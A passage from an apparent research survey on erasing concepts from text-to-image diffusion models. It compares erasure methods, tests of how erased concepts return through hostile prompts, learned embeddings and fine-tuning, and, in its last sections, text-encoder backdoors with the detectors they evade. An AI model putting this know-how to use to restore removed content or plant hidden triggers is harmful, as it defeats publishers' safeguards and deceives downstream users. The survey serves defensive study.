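MACE was tested by erasing 100 celebrities from a model while trying to preserve 100 others. A face detector recognised the erased celebrities in 96.5% of the original model's pictures of them, but in only 4.3% after the edit. For the preserved celebrities, recognition fell from 93.9% to 84.6%. Without the focus on later steps, the results after editing were much worse, at 18.7% for the erased group and 61.8% for the preserved group.

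With 100 artistic styles erased, MACE's FID was 12.7 and UCE's was 77.7. UCE's developers reported a much lower 15.1 for the same number of artists, probably because they protected 900 other artists, while Lu and colleagues' comparison protected only 100. UCE seems to handle many erasures only if the developer also lists many concepts to keep.

MACE achieves a better balance but needs separate training for every concept. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that it requires a lot of computation and cannot work on autoregressive models because it relies on the denoising schedule. Lu and colleagues also saw performance decline as the number of concepts rose from 10 to 100, and warn that this could limit erasure of thousands. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later closed-form method, EMCID, that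 handles more than 1,000 edits at once.

### Training against attempts to recover the concept

Adversarial training includes simulated attacks in the erasure process. A program searches for inputs that still make the model produce the concept, trains the model to resist them, and repeats the search on the retrained model.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which adds adversarial training to ESD. The simplest version seriously damaged ordinary pictures, so AdvUnlearn also uses a penalty that keeps the edited model close to the original on a set of harmless prompts. It edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net, which gave better resistance to hostile prompts and better pictures. Other diffusion models that use the same encoder can take the edited version without further training. However, a user can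 also swap the original encoder back in more easily than they could reverse a change spread through the whole network.

RECE (Gong et al., 2024) applies the same idea to UCE. It calculates an embedding that would still produce the concept, edits the attention matrices again to redirect that embedding, and repeats. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) classes RECE as training-free because it changes the weights without gradient updates. AdvUnlearn's repeated search and training are slower. Both methods defend best against the kinds of input that their own search can find.

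### Images, internal representations and flow transformers

A concept's name poorly describes the many ways the concept can look. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents TICoE, which uses many phrases and pictures instead. A language model supplies varied descriptions, such as "gothic church" for "church", and the method trains on random weighted averages of their embeddings. The weights are positive and sum to one, which keeps each average among the embeddings of the original phrases. The method also processes reference pictures of the concept at several scales, which helps distinguish it from similar-looking things. The training target is the same as in ESD.

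VisualErase, by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, specifies what the model should draw instead. The developers pair each source picture with an edited counterpart. A Van Gogh imitation, for example, becomes a realistic picture of the same scene. If z_src and z_ref are the latents of the two pictures, the noisy input at step t is

z_t = α_t·z_src + σ_t·ε

where α_t and σ_t set the proportions of picture and noise. The noise estimate that would lead from this input to the counterpart is

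(z_t − α_t·z_ref) / σ_t = ε + (α_t/σ_t)·(z_src − z_ref)

The right-hand side is the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the pictures. The model therefore learns to treat the unwanted content as noise and remove it.

Xiang and colleagues train this response with both the source prompt and an empty one, because an edit that depends on the prompt may leave the underlying ability intact. Another term keeps the model's behaviour on the counterparts close to the original. Without this term, FID in the Van Gogh test was 22.0, compared with 14.7 for the full method. Training took 14 minutes on an H100, not counting the time needed to prepare 1,000 picture pairs. The version for removing nudity sometimes produced blurred patches instead of clothing.

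Other methods work on representations inside the model. HiRM, by Lee and colleagues, changes only the first block of the CLIP text encoder, so that the last block's representation of "Van Gogh" moves towards a random direction or a broader term such as "painting". They chose this design after first trying to push the first block's own output towards random directions. That cut the share of inappropriate pictures on part of I2P from 24.8% to 0.75%, but it also lowered the CLIP score from 0.310 to 0.187, apparently because the early block holds features that many concepts share.

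*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a closed-form method that uses cross-attention outputs during denoising instead of text embeddings. These outputs reflect how the network uses a phrase in a particular picture, which the embedding alone can't show.

HiRM's edited encoder also works in Flux without retraining. This depends on a shared CLIP encoder, so the same file would not fit FLUX.2, which has a different text encoder. Methods that edit the image generator need more adaptation. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD is "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 because of its sampling schedule. That conclusion seems too broad. Like the guidance formula, the ESD target works unchanged with velocities in place of noise estimates:

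v(z_t, ∅) − η · [v(z_t, c) − v(z_t, ∅)]

*FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains on this kind of target. That method adds one term to suppress attention to the concept's name and others to protect unrelated concepts. The paper also describes DVE, which edits the velocity during generation, using the difference between the velocities for the unwanted concept and for a harmless "anchor" to redirect the picture. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, DVE needs no training and leaves the weights unchanged. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead treats erasure as reward optimisation.

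The choice of layers carries over less easily, since Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention layers for a method like UCE to edit.

### Damage to quality and neighbouring concepts

Xiang and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same 30,000 everyday captions to measure quality. "Remaining" is the share of test pictures that still contained the concept when ordinary prompts asked for it:

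| Method | Van Gogh remaining | FID | CLIP | Nudity remaining | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 14.0 | 26.6 | 35.6% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 2% | 14.5 | 25.9 | 2.5% | 13.6 | 25.6 |
| UCE | not tested | – | – | 0% | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| MACE | 4% | 12.4 | 23.5 | 0% | 12.8 | 24.2 |
| RECE | 18% | 13.8 | 26.6 | 0.8% | 14.5 | 26.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 14.1 | 26.2 | 0% | 15.4 | 24.1 |
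| VisualErase | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 | 0% | 15.5 | 26.6 |

MACE has the best FID in both tests but a much lower CLIP score than the original model. Its pictures look realistic but follow their prompts less closely, which FID alone would not show. AdvUnlearn lost little when removing the style but lost 2.5 CLIP points when removing nudity. RECE preserved quality well but left the Van Gogh style in 18% of pictures. The style percentages are consistent with 50 test pictures per method, so a gap of 2 points would be a single picture. VisualErase's developers ran the comparison and may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

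Both quality scores miss much of the damage to neighbouring concepts, because everyday captions rarely mention those concepts. Li and colleagues therefore erased a gun and a tench, a kind of fish, and counted how often the model could still draw related things. The original model successfully drew a goldfish for 98% of requests. Erasing the tench lowered this to 76% with ESD and 60% with UCE, but only to 96% with TICoE.

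Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses pictures, shows the problem with CLIP most clearly. After erasing guns, Co-Erasing and TICoE had the same CLIP score, 0.304, but Co-Erasing could draw a camera only 40% of the time, compared with 92% for TICoE. Li and colleagues designed both TICoE and this test, so TICoE's lead needs independent confirmation, though the general scores are weak regardless of which method is better.

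*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) provides broader evidence with a benchmark of 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and logos. It tests how well five erasure methods preserve random concepts and concepts similar to the erased one. For objects, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both kinds correctly about 94% of the time. After erasure with MACE, the figures were 91.6% for random objects and 79.4% for similar ones. They were 93.4% and 86.0% with UCE, and 87.8% and 74.6% with ESD. For example, a model edited to erase bicycles had trouble drawing motorbikes.

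Rankings of erasure methods can change with the experimental set-up. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), UCE erased objects most completely but preserved other objects worst, and ESD erased least. In EMMA, ESD erased more objects than UCE when prompts named them, and preserved fewer other objects. The choice of concepts and preservation lists probably explains part of the disagreement.

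EMMA also reports that edited models took two to ten times as long to generate a picture. Erasure is unlikely to slow generation in general, because ESD and UCE only change the values of existing weights. Differences in software seem a more likely cause, since MACE's measured time varied from 4.3 to 19.2 seconds between categories even though its network stayed the same size.

### Prompts that describe the concept without naming it

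A good score on ordinary prompts shows that people who ask for the concept by name will rarely get it from the edited model, provided nobody changes its weights again. That is useful to someone building an app for honest users. The score doesn't show that the model can no longer draw the concept, because the edit may only have broken the link between the name and the picture.

Wei and colleagues tested this with descriptions that leave out the name, such as an account of a dog's tail and temperament. They counted an erasure as successful if a classifier did not find the object in the picture:

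| Method | Object named | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.7% | 29.3% | 23.2% |
| ESD | 89.7% | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| UCE | 82.6% | 78.0% | 73.8% |
| MACE | 98.6% | 76.4% | 70.5% |

The first row matters because the original model often fails to draw an object from a description. With long descriptions, the original model drew the object 76.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% after MACE, so MACE prevented about 62% of the pictures of the object that the original would have produced. When the prompt named the object, MACE prevented more than 98%.

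High scores on descriptions of celebrities are very weak evidence of erasure. The original model already scored 92.5% on long descriptions, because it could not identify the person without a name. On long descriptions of unsafe content, the three erasure methods scored only a little higher than the original model's 60.6%: MACE scored 65.5%, UCE 66.7% and ESD 70.7%.

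## Whether removed concepts can return

Erasure that only breaks the link between a concept's name and its image gives an open-weight model weak protection, because users can give the model inputs other than words. They can also train it further, and suppression that works at release may not survive that training, even if nobody is trying to undo it. Most of the evidence on both points comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

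### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

The usual sign of a successful erasure is that the edited model responds to the concept's name with a coherent picture of something else. This is weak evidence, because a diffusion model also makes a coherent picture from a string of random letters. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways in which an edit could have this effect. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit changes where the prompt steers the picture, and the ability to draw the concept may remain. In "destruction-based removal", the edit makes pictures of the concept improbable whatever the input. (A different Lu led the work on MACE.)

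Bayes' rule helps to show the difference. For a picture x and a concept's name c, the direction that makes the picture more probable given the name has two parts:

∇log P(x | c) = ∇log P(x) + ∇log P(c | x)

The term ∇log P(x) points towards pictures that are probable without any prompt, and ∇log P(c | x) points towards pictures that match the concept's name, c. Avoidance mainly changes the second term, so a user may still be able to generate the concept without using its name. Destruction lowers P(x) for all pictures of the concept. This should also prevent users from generating it in other ways, but it can make similar pictures less probable.

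Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three painting styles. Four of the methods were UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD. The other three change the network more aggressively. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at estimating the noise in pictures of the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and fine-tunes the model to resist them.

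The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often the edited model could still draw unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Hostile prompt | Unfinished picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
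| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

A learned embedding is a list of numbers that takes the place of a word and is fitted with white-box access to the model. In the "unfinished picture" test, the edited model completes an image that the original model began. The "added noise" test adds random noise to the picture while the model is making it.

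All seven edits look nearly perfect when tested with ordinary prompts, but their results differ on the other tests. RECE is among the strongest methods against hostile prompts, resisting them about as well as gradient ascent does, but the removed concept returned in 58% of its learned-embedding tests.

The methods that resisted recovery best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The unedited model drew the 13 concepts recognisably 78% of the time, but after gradient ascent or STEREO a model drew unrelated concepts only about 52% of the time. Part of their resistance could therefore come from a general loss of drawing ability. That can't explain all of it, because losing a third of the model's drawing ability would reduce UCE's 71% only to about 50%, far above the 0.6% for gradient ascent.

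The images that the edited models produced in place of the concept give some independent support for the distinction. As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of the edit, gradient ascent and Task Vector often settled on one consistent substitute, while ESD produced more varied images. This fits the theory, which predicts the nearest thing the model can still draw if the name continues to steer it towards the lost concept, and something like the output for an empty prompt if the name no longer steers it anywhere in particular.

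The two categories overlap, however. Task Vector did well against learned embeddings, but it could still fill in the missing part of a Van Gogh painting recognisably. STEREO's rate on unfinished pictures rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model had completed more of the image beforehand. Some tests also favour recovery. For the added-noise figures, the testers made several pictures and kept the one that best matched the concept, so a single picture would have given lower rates.

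HiRM edits only the CLIP text encoder, so the image generator can still draw whatever it could before the edit. Lee and colleagues ran two of the same tests on HiRM. The concept returned in 9.4% of unfinished pictures and 7.0% of pictures with added noise, compared with 42.7% and 21.9% for UCE. HiRM also kept unrelated concepts intact, with a score of 81.1%. The low recovery rates show that the edited encoder is hard to get around in these tests, but they don't show that the concept has been destroyed, since someone with the weights could put the original encoder back.

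The comparison with UCE is also a little uncertain, because Lee and colleagues copied the other methods' figures from the earlier study. HiRM scored higher on unrelated concepts than the unedited model did in that study (78%), which suggests that the two set-ups differed slightly.

HiRM may be more useful as an addition to other methods. On FLUX.1 [dev], one published set of hostile prompts produced nudity in 88% of attempts on the original model, 41% after erasure with ESD, and 13% after erasure with both ESD and HiRM. Images matched ordinary captions almost equally well with and without HiRM.

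### Learned embeddings and inverted latents

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of input that all have ordinary uses. Most people type text prompts. Some use learned embeddings to personalise a model, for example with pictures of their own dog. Photo editors often use an inverted latent, which is starting noise calculated from an existing picture so that denoising leads back to that picture.

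The benchmark covers ten everyday classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. An object detector measures how often the erased class appears. For the two non-text inputs, "white-box" means the testers prepared the input on the edited model, and "black-box" means they prepared it on the original model and then transferred it to the edited one. Receler is an erasure method that uses adversarial training.

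| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Hostile prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent, black-box, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, white-box, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's adversarial training protected it against adversarially worded prompts, but much less against the other inputs. The white-box results are the relevant ones for open-weight models, although Weng and colleagues say white-box access is rarely realistic.

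For inverted latents, rates above 90% do not prove that the concept is still in the weights. Turning a picture into noise and back with the same network and an empty prompt nearly restores the original picture, so even a network that had never learned to draw an aeroplane could reproduce one. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the latent preserves information about the concept. The similar results for UCE in the black-box and white-box tests, 95.2% and 94.9%, are consistent with this explanation, because UCE changes how the network handles particular words and an empty prompt contains none of them.

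Learned embeddings raise a milder version of the same problem. They normally let an unchanged model draw a subject it has never seen, using a few reference pictures, so the testers' pictures may supply part of what the model draws. But the result also depends on the edit. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the rate was 0.6% for gradient ascent and 71.2% for UCE. A useful control would be to run the same test on a model that had never learned the concept. If it succeeded equally often, the test would be measuring what the testers had supplied.

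The inverted-latent results matter for image editing, whatever they show about the weights. After a concept is erased, the model can still reproduce or alter an uploaded picture that contains it. Weng and colleagues propose a countermeasure, IRECE, which uses cross-attention to locate the concept in the picture and replaces that part with fresh noise during generation. In the white-box test with an empty prompt, it reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Like the safety filter, IRECE is separate code that users of a downloaded model can leave out.

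### An audit of internal features

Auditors can also look inside the model with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that expresses a layer's activations, the numbers the layer computes while making a picture, as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. A feature often corresponds to something fairly specific, such as fur or wheels, which makes two models easier to compare.

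In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this technique in an audit method called SAE-Audit. They applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4: four objects, four painting styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. The audit first checks that the original model generates the concept and the edited model doesn't. In about a fifth of the candidate cases, the edited model still generated it. Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough suitable cases for the full test.

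The auditors then identify features that respond less strongly to the concept in the edited model than in the original. While the edited model generates new scenes, they give these features the values from the original model, leaving the weights and prompt unchanged. A detector checks whether the concept appears. As a control, they repeat the test with the same values placed on randomly chosen features.

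With ESD-x, the detector found the concept in 74% of cat tests and 100% of bicycle tests, compared with none for the random controls. For Monet's style, the rate was zero with all six erasure methods. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if its rate was at least 20 percentage points above the control and a statistical test favoured it. By this standard, concepts recovered in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted material.

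The random controls show that an arbitrary disturbance of the network would not have brought the concept back. They don't show that the edited model still contained it, because the auditors supplied information from the original model. In a further check, the supplied signal could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model may have kept most of the information it needs to draw a cat, or the signal may have supplied much of it. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information remains after erasure.

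The rates in the main results are probably too high as well. Shi and colleagues ran every test with two rules for choosing which layers to examine, and the main results show whichever rule worked better for each combination. The rules recovered 22 and 37 of the 67 combinations separately, and 40 when the better result was chosen each time. Some of the test scenes had also influenced earlier decisions about the method. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images for cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with 76% in the main results. It found none in the 48 controls, so the effect is unlikely to be chance, but it was too small to count as recovery by their standard.

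A detector can also respond to a texture or a fragment of an object. Some of the "cats" were patches of fur with no animal, and some images from the bicycle tests were filled with repeated bicycle frames that left no room for the person in the prompt. Three people judged another sample of images, generated after cats had been erased from the model with UCE. They found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 controls. This result supports a real effect for one concept and one erasure method.

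The zero for Monet has the opposite weakness, because a different signal did bring back Monet's brushwork. That signal averaged the original model's response over all its activations instead of selecting a few features. Painting styles may be spread over too many features for a selective test to capture. SAE-Audit can therefore show that a concept is recoverable, but a negative result applies only to the signals tested.

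There is little evidence yet that the findings carry over to newer models. In a pilot on FLUX.1 [schnell] with one dog breed and a different erasure method, the detector detected the breed in 11 of 48 test images and 8 of 48 control images, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Harmless fine-tuning

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported that suppressed content can reappear when someone fine-tunes an edited model on harmless images, even if they aren't trying to recover it. In *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues, who also developed TICoE, measured this effect for several erasure methods. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained the model on four unrelated pictures of a dog.

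They used LoRA and two other kinds of fine-tuning: DreamBooth, which teaches the model a subject from a few pictures, and Custom Diffusion, which changes only selected parts of the network. These were the shares of test prompts that produced a gun:

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
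| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

Li and colleagues designed SHACE, and ResAlign is an earlier method with the same aim. The percentages are consistent with 50 pictures per test. ESD's increase from 2% to 24% would then be from 1 picture to 12, which is too large to attribute to chance. SHACE's 6% would be 3 pictures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 17%, so we can't reliably rank SHACE against ResAlign from the table.

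Fine-tuning did not consistently bring removed concepts back, even when they had been removed by the same method. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, one measure of ESD's vulnerability to hostile prompts rose from 20% to 51%, while another fell from 47% to 24%. The rate at which ordinary prompts produced nudity with ESD rose from 44% to 57% after LoRA but fell to 34% after Custom Diffusion. Fine-tuning changes the whole model, and some of the changes may interfere with a particular way of reaching the concept.

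Initial suppression also poorly predicted whether a concept would stay removed after fine-tuning. Co-Erasing produced nudity in 2% of tests before fine-tuning with DreamBooth and 30% afterwards, whereas ResAlign's rate rose only from 12% to 14%. The absolute rates need some caution because Li and colleagues counted exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so a picture of someone in sandals could count as a failure. Comparisons between methods are less affected, unless one method tends to produce more pictures of people than another.

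*Safety Alignment Backfires* proposes a remedy for users who want to keep the safeguard. The publisher stores the suppression in a separate "safety LoRA", an add-on that the user removes before fine-tuning, so that the new training can't alter it, and reattaches afterwards. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers could do this for every customer, but with downloaded weights the safeguard depends on the user choosing to reattach the add-on.

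### Leaving stable attention heads alone

SHACE tries to put the erasure in parts of the network where later training is less likely to undo it. An attention layer does its calculation several times in parallel, with different matrices, and each parallel calculation is called a head. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on several unrelated subjects and measured how much each head's output changed. For each head, they found the r directions in which the output varied most, before and after training, and compared them with

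Sim = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

The columns of U₀ and U are the main directions before and after fine-tuning, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Sim is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If a single direction (r = 1) turns by 30 degrees, Sim is cos²(30°) = 0.75.

A head could keep its directions but become much stronger or weaker, so the method also measures |log(m/m₀)|, where m₀ and m are the average size of the output before and after training. Doubling and halving that size both give 0.69. A head gets a high stability score if its directions and strength barely change under any of the three kinds of fine-tuning.

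Li and colleagues then examined models that were fine-tuned after erasure. The stable heads' outputs were closer to those of the unedited model than other heads' outputs were. They argue that this happens because ordinary training keeps reusing these heads in their original form, so an erasure that depends on changing them is easily lost. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure and trains the rest with a target like ESD's.

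The experiments support freezing heads more clearly than they support this explanation. After DreamBooth, the rate for guns rose from 0% to 34% with no heads frozen, but only from 0% to 6% with SHACE. Freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones worked about as well, with increases from 2% to 4% and from 0% to 4%. Choosing stable heads did help against hostile prompts. In one test after fine-tuning, these prompts succeeded 16% of the time against SHACE, 42% with random heads and 38% with the least stable ones. But most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when the rates were 10%, 34% and 28%. Choosing stable heads therefore seems to have improved the original erasure more than its persistence.

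Freezing is easy to add to other methods. When Li and colleagues added it to ESD, the rate for guns after DreamBooth was 10% instead of 24%. SHACE's own rate was 8% even after three times as much fine-tuning, and the model learned the new dog about as well as an unedited model did. However, developers must measure the heads' stability again for every new model, and Li and colleagues tested SHACE only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0.

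### Simulating later training

ResAlign and meta-unlearning are applied before a model is released. They simulate how a user might fine-tune the model, then adjust its starting weights so that the fine-tuned version is less harmful.

ResAlign aims to keep the concept suppressed at the end of ordinary fine-tuning. Simulating every training step would be expensive, so it uses a shortcut from optimisation theory called a Moreau envelope. If θ is the released set of weights and L is the user's training loss, the shortcut looks for nearby weights w that minimise

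L(w) + ‖w − θ‖² / (2γ)

Minimising the loss L fits w to the user's pictures, the second term keeps w near θ, and γ sets how far w can move. The developers use the solution in place of the fine-tuned model and can calculate how it would change if they adjusted θ. They repeat this for several fine-tuning settings so that the protection doesn't depend on a single one.

Li and colleagues object that ResAlign depends on the kinds of fine-tuning its developers thought to simulate. The same is partly true of SHACE, which chooses its heads using three kinds of fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues tested both methods with two other kinds, ResAlign's rate for guns was 14% and 12%, while SHACE's was 4% in both cases. But ResAlign was steadier under hostile prompts for nudity. On one measure, its rate stayed between 38% and 40%, while SHACE's rose from 14% to as much as 32%, which was still lower than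 ResAlign's.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, deal with a harder case, in which the user trains on the erased concept itself. They note that a model without nudity still has related harmless concepts, such as skin, which make relearning easier. Meta-unlearning tries to make those related concepts break down if someone retrains the model on the unwanted one. It adds a training goal that is approximately

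−L_c + τ‖g‖² + τζ · (g · h)

L_c is the model's loss on pictures of the unwanted concept, g is the gradient of that loss, and h is the gradient of the loss on harmless pictures. The step size of the simulated fine-tuning is τ, and ζ is the weight of the last term. Training minimises the whole expression. A small ‖g‖² slows relearning because the user's training has little gradient to follow. When g · h is negative, relearning the unwanted concept makes harmless pictures worse.

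Suppose g = (2, 0), h = (−1, 1), and the user takes a step of size 0.1. The weights move by −0.1 × (2, 0) = (−0.2, 0). The loss on the unwanted concept falls by about 0.4, and the loss on harmless pictures rises by 0.2.

In one test, retraining a model that had unlearned nudity at first left it unable to draw a woman, and the picture had no human features. As training continued, it could draw women again, though the pictures remained poor.

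### Deliberate retraining

Gao and colleagues combined meta-unlearning with six variants of existing erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained each model on either harmless or harmful pictures and measured how often it produced nudity. These are the results for three of the variants after the longest training runs:

| Method | Before | After harmless training | After harmful training |
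|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u (η = 1) | 6.3% | 14.8% | 34.5% |
| ESD-u with meta-unlearning | 0.0% | 4.2% | 26.1% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 36.6% |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1.4% | 4.2% | 25.4% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 7.7% | 22.5% |
| RECE with meta-unlearning | 4.2% | 5.6% | 13.4% |

The effect of meta-unlearning is very probably real, because the version with it had the lower rate in every comparison, across all six variants, every training length, the two harmful datasets and the harmless one. The difference between 34.5% and 26.1% alone could be chance, since the figures are consistent with 142 test pictures, and the difference would then be 12 pictures.

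However, meta-unlearning only delays the concept's return under harmful training. The ESD-u model with meta-unlearning needed about twice as much of this training to reach the same level as the ordinary version. Doubling a short training run might deter someone who is merely curious, but it is little extra work for anyone determined to restore the concept. The benefit is clearer for harmless training, since the rates stayed below 6% in all three cases.

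Li and colleagues acknowledge that methods which erase a concept by changing the weights, including SHACE, offer no general guarantee against deliberate retraining on that concept. Fine-tuning can teach a model things it never knew, as Creţu and colleagues showed with a new cartoon character. Even if a method erased a concept completely, a user could therefore teach it again from scratch, perhaps with only a modest set of pictures. Filtering the training data has the same limit. To do better, a defence has to make the concept harder for the model to learn, as meta-unlearning attempts to do.

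Tamper resistance, meaning how hard it is to undo a safeguard by changing the weights, is therefore better reported as an amount of effort than as a yes or no. A useful test would measure how many pictures and how much computing power it takes to bring a concept back to a given rate, and compare that with what it takes to teach the concept to a model that never had it. It would cover several kinds of fine-tuning, because ESD's results differed so much between them. Such a test could check Black Forest Labs' expectation that the safeguards in FLUX.2 increase the resources an attacker needs.

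## Hidden triggers, poisoned data and protective changes to images

Changing a model's weights can restore what its publisher removed or add something the next user doesn't know about. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains its trigger, which may be a word, an unusual character or a whole sentence. Artists use related techniques to protect themselves, changing their pictures before publishing them so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing or picks up a mark the artist can detect later.

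### An early backdoor in a text encoder

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered only the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion. The model behaved as usual on ordinary prompts. When a prompt contained the trigger, the model either generated a scene chosen in advance, regardless of the rest of the prompt, or added a chosen attribute to the requested picture. An attacker would need a copy of the public encoder and some English text, but no access to the victim's system or to the encoder's original training data.

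Many image models use CLIP without training it further, so normal use wouldn't remove the backdoor. Struppek and colleagues point out that the technique can also be protective, by making an encoder ignore words for nudity or violence, much as some erasure methods do.

Users can detect any change to a supposed copy of the official encoder by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the publisher's. This doesn't work for a derivative model, which is meant to differ from the original, so researchers look for traces that a backdoor leaves while the model generates an image.

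### What the detectors look for

Most of these detectors examine one prompt at a time and estimate whether it has set off a backdoor. Checking whether a model contains a backdoor at all would be more useful to someone who has just downloaded it, but this is much harder because almost any combination of words could be the trigger.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, use the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word. In a normal picture of a boat on a lake, "boat" and "lake" have different maps. In a backdoored model, the trigger tends to make the other words' maps resemble its own. The simpler of two tests measures how far the maps differ from their average:

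F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of words, Mᵢ is the map for word i and M̄ is the average map. The test flags a prompt if F is below a threshold. Suppose a prompt has two words and the picture has two regions. If the maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and F is 0.71. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), F drops to 0.07.

This test detected 97.8% of the prompts that triggered the kind of backdoor described by Struppek and colleagues, and 92.5% of its alarms were correct. For a backdoor in the denoising network, it detected 95.8% of the triggered prompts, but only 66.1% of its alarms were correct. If the test used equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts, it must have flagged about half of the harmless ones. The second test trains a classifier on how the maps vary together. It raised the share of correct alarms to 80.2%, and its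 average F1 score over both backdoors was 88.9%.

### Where detection fails

T2IShield depends on the trigger changing the other words' attention maps. *PEPPER* (2025) reports that two kinds of backdoor don't cause this change, one that uses a learned embedding and one that edits the attention layers directly.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, compared several detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including their own, SET. NaviT2I masks one word at a time and looks for unusual changes in the network's activity. UFID needs only the finished pictures, and becomes suspicious if they stay very similar when the prompt changes. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing:

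| Detector | Trigger is an odd character | Backdoor edits the attention layers | Trigger is the sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, second test | 99.9 | 45.0 | 5.5 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| UFID | 37.4 | 49.0 | 13.7 |
| SET | 99.6 | 83.4 | 92.9 |

T2IShield's score of 5.5 is far worse than guessing. The sentence-structure backdoor was designed to leave few traces inside the model, and it evidently makes triggered prompts look more normal than harmless ones. Reversing T2IShield's rule would catch these prompts but miss the obvious triggers.

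SET disturbs the model by multiplying the scores in an attention layer by factors between 0.2 and 20, then measures how much the layer's output changes. If two words have scores of 2 and 1, the softmax normally gives them weights of 73% and 27%. A factor of 0.2 makes the weights almost equal, at 55% and 45%, while a factor of 7 gives nearly all the weight to the first word. SET learns from 1,000 harmless prompts how the output normally changes, and flags prompts for which it changes differently. The accompanying theorem adds little support because it assumes that harmless prompts differ in sensitivity from those SET is meant to flag, and it covers only factors close to 1.

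SET's accuracy on the sentence-structure backdoor was only 64.9%, despite the AUC of 92.9. It usually ranked triggered prompts as more suspicious than harmless ones but put the cut-off in the wrong place. A defender with examples of triggered prompts could choose a better cut-off, but someone checking an unknown model has no such examples.

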